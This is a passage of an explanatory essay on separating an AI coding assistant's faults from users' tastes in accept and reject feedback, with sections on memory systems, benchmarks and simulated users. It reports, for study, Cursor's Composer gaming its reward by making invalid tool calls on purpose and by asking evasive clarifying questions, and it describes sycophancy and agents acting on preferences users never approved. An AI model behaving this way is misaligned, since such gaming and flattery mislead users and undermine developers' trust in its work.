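Bayesian estimates, such as those from the hierarchical models described earlier, solve part of the problem. Denrell proves that Bayesian learners' beliefs are correct on average even when good early results lead to more trials. But in the normal case he analyses, most learners end up with estimates below the prior average, offset by a minority with estimates above it. A company could therefore estimate accurately how much its users like tests on average, while most individual profiles underestimate it.

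### Forgetting the right part of the record

Denrell and March also found that the bias shrinks when learning is slower, less precise or less reliably remembered. An assistant that forgets old rejections will try A again sooner. They object to this remedy because it also makes a learner persist with options that really are bad. The developer would keep seeing the loops she dislikes because the assistant had forgotten that she rejected them.

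Separate estimates avoid most of this problem. A new version of the assistant makes the old evidence about *c* obsolete but doesn't change her taste in tests, so the company can discard the evidence about *c* and keep the evidence about her taste. To do that, it has to store each decision with the version that produced the output and the result of any correctness check, rather than only a note such as "doesn't like tests".

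Other people can also break the pattern. The web page *Hot Stove Effect*, which summarises this research, notes that friends and bosses expose people to activities they would otherwise have avoided. An assistant could use her colleagues' decisions in the same way. If, after an upgrade, they start accepting changes that include tests, the assistant has a good reason to offer her one.

### When the user avoids the stove

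The user can hold on to an outdated belief too. After a month of broken tests, the developer may reject A on sight, even though the new version gets it right. If the assistant then offers A again, the developer rejects correct work, and those rejections look exactly like evidence of taste.

In the driving-clip experiment described earlier, doubts about an agent's skill changed people's preferences slightly. Shaheen, West and Zhang, in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, tested whether beliefs about how the world works also matter. They asked 211 people, most of them students, to help plan routes for an elf who wants to reach a cookie without falling into a hole. Some participants read that the ground was stable, and others that it was slippery near the edges. The goal was the same for everyone, and no participant saw the elf walk a planned route, so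 they couldn't learn from the outcome.

Participants gave feedback by choosing between two routes, by dragging parts of a route elsewhere, or by placing obstacles that forced the elf to plan again. With all three methods, people who thought the ground was slippery pushed the routes away from the edges. The effect through their measured belief was about half a standard deviation. The description also affected feedback in ways this belief did not account for, partly, perhaps, because people gave the feedback the text seemed to suggest. The two descriptions were also extreme, and Shaheen and colleagues did not train a model on the feedback.

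A program that assumed everyone knew the true state of the ground would infer that some people like long walks. Shaheen and colleagues add that a cautious user may stop an agent before it takes the step that would prove the fear wrong. This is the hot stove effect again, but here the user prevents the experience that would correct the user's own belief. For the shop developer, the remedy may be to show her, before she decides, that the new tests pass. Changing her profile would not address the reason for her rejections.

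### Taste read as incompetence

The opposite mistake is to treat a user's dislike as the assistant's fault. If the company makes this mistake in a model that serves all its users, people who never rejected anything can stop getting work they wanted.

Suppose an assistant's code is always correct, and each of its 100 users wants it in one of two styles. Twenty heavy users want style X and make 40 decisions a day each, while 80 light users want style Y and make 5 each. The assistant picks a style at random, and users accept the style they want and reject the other. The heavy users make 800 of the 1,200 daily decisions, so style X has an acceptance rate of 67% and style Y has a rate of 33%.

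A company that treated these acceptance rates as a measure of competence would conclude that code in style Y fails two times out of three. It might send that code for extra review or look for bugs that don't exist. If it trained the shared model to raise the acceptance rate, the model would move towards style X, which 80% of its users don't want. Giving every user equal weight would move the model towards style Y instead, but then the other 20% would lose the style they want. Each user's tastes should go in that user's preference model, and the shared model should stay able to write both styles.

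Treating a user's taste as the assistant's mistake is also harder to undo than the reverse. The company can quickly delete a false line from one user's profile, but if it has trained a shared model away from a style, it probably has to train the model again, with few recent decisions about that style to learn from.

Cursor, the code editor company, is exploring versions of its coding model for particular organisations or types of work where coding patterns differ from the average (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*). This would keep one team's conventions out of other teams' assistants, although people within a team would still share a model.

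### Two faults in Cursor's rewards

A March 2026 post by Jackson and colleagues describes what happened when Cursor trained its Composer model on users' reactions. Composer is an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code. Like Cursor's suggestion model, it learns in repeated rounds from users' responses to the current version. Each round takes about five hours and ends with evaluations that the new version must pass before release.

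Composer twice learned to avoid a penalty without doing better work.

The first case involved tool calls, the structured commands an agent uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid calls. Composer learned to make invalid calls on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, because that way it never received a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as negative.

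A made-up example shows why the rule had this effect. Suppose a success scores 1, a failure scores −1 and a discarded example scores 0. If the model gets a task right 30% of the time, an honest attempt scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average. A broken call is discarded and scores 0, so it is the better choice. Once a broken call scores −1, the honest attempt is better.

Discarding the examples would also have distorted any estimate of the model's competence. Suppose the model gets 90% of 60 easy tasks right and 30% of 40 hard ones, so it completes 54 + 12 = 66 of the 100. If it breaks its calls on all the hard tasks and the company throws those examples away, it completes only 54, but its measured success rate rises from 66% to 90% because the failures are missing from the log.

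In the second case, part of the reward depended on the edits that Composer made. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it could not be penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor does want the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, but this reward never began to discourage asking. Jackson and colleagues write that the rate of editing would have fallen steeply if they had left the reward alone. They noticed the change through monitoring and altered the reward until the rate stabilised, but they do not say what the new reward is.

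A clarifying question helps when an assistant is unsure what the user wants, but it does little when the assistant understands the request and is likely to write faulty code. Composer was asking clarifying questions to avoid the consequences of its weak coding ability. If the shop developer has asked for three retries with her own helper function, asking her again whether she wants retries will not make the code work. A single reward for the whole exchange doesn't distinguish useful questions from evasive ones. A company could look for evasive questions by checking how often the assistant asks for clarification on hard tasks whose requests are already clear.

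All of this is the company's own account, and outsiders have no published data to check it against. The same is true of the improvements it reports for Composer 1.5 in a comparison between groups of users. The measure of how often the agent's edits stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and the measure of dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The two failures are still believable, because a company has little reason to invent embarrassing ones and both follow from the rewards as described.

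### When approval rewards pleasing the user

Jackson and colleagues argue that this kind of cheating is harder to get away with when the users are real, because people with work to do will complain, whereas cheating in a simulation only raises the model's score. They write that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it makes the model better by definition.

That works for faults that users notice. For the rest, an assistant can earn more approval by making its faults harder to see. Return to the running example, in which *c* = 0.8 and *t* = 0.75, and suppose that the user misses 40% of the faults. The company can improve the code, or it can make the assistant's explanations sound so confident that she misses 80% of them:

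| Version | Correct | Faults she misses | She accepts | Faulty and accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 40% | 66% | 6% |
| Better code | 85% | 40% | 68% | 4.5% |
| More confident explanations | 80% | 80% | 72% | 12% |

Training on acceptance would favour the third version, even though it is no more competent than the first and she misses twice as many of its faults. This can happen without anyone intending it if some of the model's attempts sound more confident than others and she accepts those more often.

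*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of the truth. In the best-known case, in April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, within days of its release because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably helped weaken the main reward that limited such behaviour. The small group of users who tried the update before its release had seemed to like it. OpenAI had made several changes at once, so the episode doesn't show how much the ratings contributed.

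Sycophancy involves confusing the two estimates. A user may really like flattery, so a high *t* for it can be accurate, but the mistake is to let that approval raise *c*. Checking correctness separately, and giving no credit for pleasing work that fails the check, removes much of the incentive to flatter. It can't help with questions that nobody can check, such as whether the developer's business plan is any good, and flattery is hardest to recognise on those questions.

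### Silence stored as a standing preference

An assistant that keeps written notes about its users can make a related mistake without any training. It suggests something, the user carries on with her work, and the assistant records the suggestion as her preference.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, tested this with constructed conversations. In each one, an assistant proposes a lasting arrangement, such as always registering the user for in-person sessions. They took 40 conversations in which the user explicitly agreed, with words like "Always do that for me", and wrote new versions in which she only moved the task along, with a reply like "Email me the schedule and the address." In a third version she changed the subject. Three memory systems then processed the conversations. The table shows how many of the notes they kept about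 the proposal described it as a general preference:

| Memory system | She agreed explicitly | She moved the task along | She changed the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 83% | 22% | 10% |
| MemOS | 57% | 5% | 2% |
| LangMem | 84% | 79% | 77% |
| Average | 75% | 35% | 30% |

The 35% average for implicit acceptance comes mostly from LangMem, which treated the three replies almost the same. The other two systems rarely turned an implicit acceptance into a standing preference, so the mistake is avoidable.

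The problem affects agents' later actions as well as their notes. When a similar situation came up later, agents carried out the proposal without asking in 31% of cases after an implicit acceptance, 31% after a change of subject and 43% after explicit agreement. Chen and colleagues do not score the cases after an implicit acceptance as errors, since it is debatable what such a reply permits. A request for this week's schedule, for example, clearly allows the assistant to send it but is weak evidence about next month's sessions.

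Implicit acceptance is also the most common reply in real conversations. Among 395 proposals by an assistant in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, users accepted implicitly by moving the task along in 41% of cases and ignored the proposal in 24%. They agreed explicitly in 7% and rejected it in under 4%. Language models labelled the replies, so these shares are approximate. Even so, an assistant that waited for explicit agreement would learn from very few replies, but it would draw many false conclusions if it took every continued conversation as agreement.

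In one example from the main experiment, the assistant suggested choosing audiobooks read by their authors over ones read by celebrities. The user replied by asking when her passport expired. LangMem recorded that she "prefers author-narrated audiobooks" and wrongly added that she had chosen one. When she later asked for another audiobook, all four agents that Chen and colleagues tested followed this supposed preference without checking with her.

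Such a note can lead to new evidence that appears to support it. The assistant buys the recording read by the author, she listens without complaint, and the log records another acceptance. Her later decisions then partly reflect the assistant's first suggestion.

Chen and colleagues' remedy is a ledger that records who proposed each arrangement, whether the user accepted it, where it applies, and which words in the conversation support the entry. The agent consults it before any action with consequences. With LangMem's notes, the ledger reduced the share of cases in which the agent acted without permission from 44% to 8% for one model and from 30% to 9% for another. The agents were still unreliable. In paired conversations, the two models both acted after agreement and asked after a change of subject in 51% and 36% of pairs, up from 21% and 17%.

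Recording whether the user had agreed to a proposal mattered more than recording its content. When the researchers gave an agent using Mem0 more complete notes on what the assistant had proposed, without saying whether the user had agreed, the agent carried out ignored proposals 53% of the time instead of 26%. A ledger that records the user's response could also record the cause of each rejection. A later version of the assistant can correctly interpret a record such as "Rejected a change with tests, and the tests were failing."

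### When one score is enough

There is a good case for ignoring causes altogether. In the example with A and B, the acceptance rate, which can be calculated without knowing *c* or *t*, picked the right option for as long as the assistant stayed the same. Estimating *c* and *t* separately would have led to the same choice, but it would have required checking outputs and left more room for error, because any mistake in *c* carries over into the estimate of *t*.

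Cursor Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit as she types, is a practical example. Jain explains its training with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the user would accept with probability *p*, showing the suggestion earns on average

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The model therefore does best by showing a suggestion when *p* is above 25% and showing nothing otherwise. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's length and on jumps to other places in the code.

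A suggestion with a 10% chance of acceptance should stay hidden, whatever the reason for the low chance. Jain points out that sometimes even a perfect model couldn't know what the programmer will do next.

Cursor reports that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and saw far fewer that they didn't want. Cursor hasn't published the actual rate, but if it was 30% before, rejections would have fallen from 70 out of 100 suggestions to about 49 out of 79.

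The reward of 0 for silence resembles the loophole that Composer learned to use, since both models can avoid a penalty by not writing code. The company wants this behavior from Tab, because the programmer hasn't asked for anything and a poor suggestion interrupts her. Composer's users had made a request, so a scoring rule that suits Tab can be wrong for Composer.

A single score is enough under these conditions:

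- **The score only decides what to show next.** It must not become a statement about the user's taste, a guide to what needs repair or a reason to change the model for people with different tastes.
- **Competence is stable between collecting the decisions and using them.** Tab meets this condition by replacing its data every couple of hours, so a score hardly has time to go out of date. A profile that lasts for years will outlive many versions of the assistant.
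- **Low-scoring options still appear now and then.** Tab's training method relies on some randomness in what the model does. Without it, fresh data would cover only the options that the model already favours.
- **Accepted faults are rare or cheap.** A programmer can delete a bad line of code in seconds, but she may not be able to cancel a flight.

The last condition can fail even when the acceptance rate is high. Suppose one accepted suggestion in ten contains a fault the user misses, and each such fault reduces the suggestion's value by 10 on the scale of Tab's rewards. An accepted suggestion is then worth 0.75 − 1, or −0.25, on average, the same as a rejected one. Showing nothing would be better however often she accepts, but showing more would still raise the acceptance score.

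## Testing whether the causes were separated

A company can't check whether it has divided the rejections correctly between *c* and *t* with the usual test of a model, which is to fit it to some of the decisions and see how well it predicts the rest. Two models with the same product of *c* and *t* predict those decisions equally well, even if half of the rejected outputs are faulty under one model and none are under the other.

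Search researchers treat the two aims as different. *A Deep Recurrent Survival Model for Unbiased Ranking* (2020) distinguishes ranking results by how likely people are to click on them from ranking them by relevance. *Reaching the End of Unbiasedness* (2022) calls a method unbiased if its relevance estimates equal the true relevance on average, and consistent if they would equal it after infinitely many interactions. An assistant's estimates of *c* and *t* should meet the same standards, but nobody knows the true values behind a real log. A company can get around this by simulating decisions from values it chooses, by waiting for one of the true values to change, or by asking users.

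### Recovering known tastes and faults

Simulation is the easiest test to run. A program creates users with known tastes and an agent with known failure rates, and generates a log of decisions. The estimator uses only the log and whatever correctness checks the company would really have. Its estimates of *c* and *t* should match the values in the program. The simulated users can be as simple as a formula that accepts correct outputs with probability *t*.

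Gan and colleagues ran half of such a test. They gave 50 simulated users hidden habits about 60 "skills", which are tools that an agent can call, with six skills in each of ten fields. Each user made 500 requests. In one setting, a user always wanted the same skill in a given field, and in the other, the wanted skill varied from request to request with fixed probabilities. Gan and colleagues' own method, the Local Harness, keeps a record of approvals on the user's device and asks a language model only whether the request names a skill. The results below are for one of the three language models they tried:

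| Method | Fixed habits: favourites identified | Varying habits: right skill chosen | Varying habits: rank correlation with true tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model without history | 15.9% | 24.3% | 0.00 |
| Language model with the full record in its prompt | 70.9% | 32.9% | 0.27 |
| Local Harness, counting approvals | 92.5% | 41.6% | 0.29 |
| Local record that also tries uncertain skills, without a language model | 99.9% | 39.5% | 0.54 |
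| Local Harness that also tries uncertain skills | 100.0% | 46.2% | 0.54 |

The third and fourth rows show why recovery needs its own measure. Counting approvals led to the right skill slightly more often than the method in the fourth row, but it recovered the order of the users' tastes much less well. It had an advantage on the tenth of requests that named a skill, because the other method couldn't read them. With fixed habits, counting approvals made fewer wrong choices than the last method, about 126 in 500 compared with 136, although Gan and colleagues write that the last method always made the fewest.

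The study covers only half of the problem because no skill ever fails. The reward is 1 if the agent chose the skill the user wanted and 0 otherwise, so every rejection means a wrong choice of skill. In a separate test, Gan and colleagues flipped 20% of the rewards at random, which lowered the best method's accuracy from 45.6% to 37.4%. But the flips affected all skills at the same rate. A skill that the user wants with probability *Q* then earns approval with probability 0.2 + 0.6*Q*, which leaves the order of the skills unchanged. Failures that differ between skills can reverse it:

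| | User wants it | Approval with 20% of rewards flipped | Skill works | Approval with these failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Skill B | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.27 |

Adding failures like these to the study would test whether a method still ranks A above B and whether it recovers the 0.50 and 0.90 in the "works" column. The method would need some evidence of correctness, such as a record of which calls crashed. The test is also worth running without that evidence. If a method still seems to recover both numbers, its starting guesses probably happened to be right.

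Gan and colleagues also replaced every user's tastes halfway through a run to see how fast each method adapted. Changing only the failure rates instead would be more useful here, because the estimate of *c* should change while the estimate of *t* stays the same.

The simulated requests must not reveal the user's tastes. When every ordinary request described what the right skill could do, a language model with no history chose correctly 93.4% of the time, while one with the user's full record did so only 74.4% of the time. Under the definitions used here, such a description turns a taste into a requirement, so choosing correctly then depends on competence.

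A simulation that follows the estimator's own assumptions makes the estimator look more accurate than it is. The company should also simulate users who approve work unread, miss bugs or share their colleagues' tastes, and measure how much each departure from those assumptions changes the estimates.

### Predicting acceptance after an upgrade

An upgrade changes *c* and, with luck, leaves *t* alone, so models that agreed before it can disagree afterwards. Suppose a user accepts 45% of an assistant's work, and checks on samples of outputs show that a new version has raised *c* from 0.6 to 0.9. Three models that fit the old log equally well now make different predictions:

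| Stored *t* | Old *c* that the model assumed | Predicted acceptance before | Predicted acceptance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.45 | 45% | 90% |
| 0.75 | 0.60 | 45% | 67.5% |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 45% | 45% |

A model that stores only the acceptance rate also keeps predicting 45%. After 100 decisions about the new version, the observed rate has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, which is small enough to tell 45%, 67.5% and 90% apart.

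The company has to finalize each model's prediction before it uses any decisions about the new version. Otherwise, even a model that doesn't separate the causes will become accurate as it learns from the new acceptances. If the company has old logs that span a past upgrade, it can run the test on those, and the only extra work is checking a sample of outputs from each version. The samples need to be large. With only 100 checked outputs from the old version, the middle prediction could be anywhere from about 58% to 80%, even if the new *c* were known exactly.

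A prediction can be wrong even if the old estimate of *t* was right. The old log can't show whether the user wants the outputs that used to be faulty and now work. She may keep rejecting a kind of work that used to fail, or the new version may write in a different style.

This check is more informative if the upgrade improved only some kinds of work. Suppose the assistant now writes much better tests, but its code changes without tests still work as often as before. A model that has separated the causes should predict a higher acceptance rate for changes with tests and the same rate as before for the rest. A general shift in the user's mood or the assistant's style would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

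### Asking a sample of users

The most direct test is to ask some users why they rejected something. It costs more because it interrupts people, and it isn't offline, but the company needs to do it only occasionally. The number of answers needed to estimate a share to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, is at most

*n* = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 384

The company needs 384 answers, so if 30% of people respond, it has to ask about 1,280. Asking more people makes up for the missing answers but not for any difference between those who answer and those who don't. If 60% of the 384 blame a fault, the true share among everyone asked could be anywhere from 18% to 88%, depending on the 896 who didn't answer. Asking one quick question at the moment of rejection should raise the response rate, and checking a sample of the unanswered cases for correctness would show whether they differ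 from the answered ones.

The formula also assumes independent answers. If each user answers four times, and answers from the same user have a correlation of 0.3, then 384 answers give only as much precision as about 200 independent ones. Asking each user once avoids this.

The question should allow several reasons, including third causes and "I don't know". The answers show why the user thinks she accepted or rejected the output, not whether the output was correct. So the company should compare users' reasons with its cause probabilities, and compare the results of correctness checks with *c*.

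A calibration table makes the first comparison. The company sorts the rejections by the estimated probability that a fault caused them, divides them into groups, and sees how often the users in each group named a fault. An invented example with 384 answers:

| Group of 96 answers | Average estimated probability of a fault | Users who named a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.10 | 22 (23%) |
| Second | 0.35 | 38 (40%) |
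| Third | 0.65 | 56 (58%) |
| Highest | 0.90 | 68 (71%) |

The model is overconfident at both ends of the scale, even though its average estimate of 50% is close to the 48% in the users' answers. When it rates a fault as almost certain, nearly three users in ten give only other reasons. The margin of error for each group is at most ten percentage points, so the gaps in the top and bottom rows are unlikely to be due to chance.

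Good calibration isn't enough either. A model that gave every rejection a probability of 0.48 would be perfectly calibrated in this sample, but it wouldn't separate one rejection from another. The shares in the last column should also differ widely between groups.

### Benchmarks with separate scores

Some recent agent benchmarks score execution and personalisation separately. They test agents, not methods for explaining rejections, but they show what separate scoring requires.

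*ADAPTARENA* (Shin, Lù and colleagues, 2026) tested web agents on 480 tasks that depended on a preference the request left out. The agents had to infer it from recordings of the user's earlier browsing. A judge model decided whether the agent's actions fitted the preference, and a program checked whether the task succeeded. Six models followed the preference in 22.5–29.8% of tasks and succeeded in 10.4–15.6%.

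For Gemini-3-Pro, the published percentages correspond to these counts:

| | Succeeded | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the preference | 63 | 70 |
| Did not follow it | 12 | 335 |

So even when the agent followed the preference, it failed more than half the time. In 31 of those 70 failures it didn't stop properly, in 19 it kept repeating the same steps, and in 15 an action such as a click didn't work. A user who rejected all 70 results would have been rejecting these faults, even though the agent had followed her preference.

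The two scores are not fully independent. The judge infers the preference from what the agent did, so an agent that understood the preference but got stuck before acting on it could lose points on both. Two ways of measuring Gemini-3-Pro's competence also give very different results. It succeeded in 82.9% of tasks when the researchers told it the preference, but in 47.4% of those where the judge found that it had followed an inferred one.

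As a control, Shin and colleagues gave agents the history of a different user with contrasting tastes. Gemini-3-Pro's success rate fell from 15.6% to 7.5%, about the same as with no history. A company could run a similar test on its own logs by swapping the stored *t* values of two users and checking whether its predictions get worse. If they don't, the model has learned nothing specific to either user. The two users should have similar overall acceptance rates, because otherwise worse predictions might only reflect that one of them accepts more readily.

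*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on 130 tasks on a simulated iPhone. Each task has one set of criteria for actions, such as making a restaurant reservation, and another for personal details, such as choosing the right restaurant. Claude Opus 5 did best, meeting 91.6% of the action criteria and 69.4% of the personal ones. It fully succeeded in only 47.7% of tasks because success required meeting every criterion. The personal criteria cover tastes as well as facts that only the user can supply, such as how many people are coming to dinner.

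There is good evidence that these two scores measure different things. When the researchers made Claude Sonnet 5 ask about unclear details before it started, its personal score rose from 64.8% to 77.8%, while its action score barely changed, from 83.1% to 82.0%. The scores in the PARPO experiment described earlier failed this kind of test, because removing either reward lowered both scores. But all the tasks in *iPrefBench* concern one invented person, so the benchmark can't test whether an agent can tell two users apart.

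*KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) included 42 fully specified phone tasks as a baseline for execution, alongside 86 that depended on the user's preferences. Of Claude Sonnet 4.6's errors on the preference tasks, 93.8% came from failing to clarify what the user wanted or from applying only part of it. Execution was a much larger problem in *ADAPTARENA*. The share of errors from each cause therefore depends heavily on the agent and the tasks, and a company can't take that share from a benchmark.

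### How closely simulated users match real ones

Users simulated with a formula are enough for a recovery test, but they can't answer an agent's questions or explain a complaint. Researchers therefore often have a language model play the user, as Ning and colleagues did. They found that 96.6% of their simulated user's answers matched its invented profile and kept to what the agent had asked. The simulated user was therefore consistent, but it may not behave like a real one.

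*TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a user's corrections into lasting rules for a coding agent, and compares a simulated user with real people. The comparison used 790 moments from the histories of five AI researchers, who had corrected the agent at 357 of them and said nothing at the other 433. The simulated user objected at 95.3% of the moments when the researcher had, and stayed silent at 94.0% of the others. But it identified the preference behind a real correction in only 66.8% of cases, so it was much better at predicting whether a person would object than why. A model of *c* and *t* can have the same weakness, and testing it on hidden decisions would not reveal it.

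Simulated users also tend to be too easy to please. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on 165 tasks. The simulated users were more cooperative and gave more positive feedback, and agents appeared more successful with them than with people. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), changing only the model that played the user shifted an agent's success rate by almost nine percentage points. A company that changed simulators between two tests could mistake that shift for a rise in *c*.

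Existing tests of simulators can miss errors like these. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) made a simulated user give one agent more favourable feedback than the others. This bias changed the agents' scores and rankings, but three existing sets of tests failed to detect it. Simulated users are therefore useful for testing whether a method can recover tastes and faults that someone has programmed in, but they are poor evidence of how many real rejections come from each.

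### Warning signs in a live system

Even a model that passed all these tests can go wrong later, as the assistant and its users change. Several signs suggest that the causes have become mixed up:

| Sign | Possible explanation |
|---|---|
| Many users' *t* for the same kind of output falls in the same week | A new version broke something, since tastes rarely change all at once |
| *t* is lowest for the work that fails the most checks | The model is counting faults as dislikes |
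| Different starting guesses lead to different estimates | The data don't determine the split |
| Acceptance rises while checked correctness stays flat or falls | Users are missing more faults |
| The assistant has almost stopped offering a style | No new decisions can correct its record |
| A user keeps objecting about a preference the assistant has already stored | The assistant knows the preference but doesn't follow it |

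None of these proves that the causes were separated. For example, users may really dislike large redesigns, which also fail more often. Measuring the assistant's behaviour helps too. Cursor, for instance, noticed that its agent was making fewer edits.

The last sign is common. Zhou and colleagues tested six models on 29 preferences taken from one person's past corrections. The models followed only 55.0% of the preferences even with all the relevant rules in the prompt, and 70.1% when a program checked the work against the applicable rules. Lowering *t* further after each repeated complaint would not help such a user, because the assistant needs to get better at following instructions.

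### When to leave the preference model unchanged

Often the evidence doesn't show why a user rejected something. The system in *TellOnce* creates no active rule when it's unclear what a correction means or where it applies. In a test on 192 written instructions, it stored 113 of the 120 that it should have kept, none of the 48 that applied only to the current task, and none of the 24 that didn't make clear when they applied. A bare rejection contains far less information than a written instruction, so learning from rejections calls for more caution.

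A similar rule for rejections would be to record a lasting dislike only if the output passed a correctness check, nothing in the project's records points to a third cause, and the evidence shows which feature the user disliked. The probability of a taste mismatch should also be high enough to justify the risk. Suppose that a false dislike does four times as much harm as waiting for more evidence. With probability *p* that the dislike is real, recording it is better if

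*p* × 1 > (1 − *p*) × 4

which means *p* must be above 0.8. In the running example, a rejected output has a 0.5 probability of being correct, so the company should wait. If the output also passed the imperfect check described earlier, the probability rises to 0.83, which is just enough. It drops to 0.70 if the check misses 40% of faults, and then the company should wait again.

This rule applies to standing preferences, such as a line in the user's profile. The running estimate of *t* needs different treatment, because leaving out only the unclear rejections would bias it upwards. In the running example, ignoring all 40 rejections and counting the 60 acceptances would give a *t* of 1. If the company has a reliable estimate of *c*, it should count each rejection at its weight of 0.5. If it doesn't, it should set aside the acceptances for that kind of work too and leave *t* as it was.

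In either case, the company should keep the full record of the decision, because later evidence may show what caused it. For example, someone may find a bug in the code the shop developer rejected, or she may reject the same loop again after it has passed every test.
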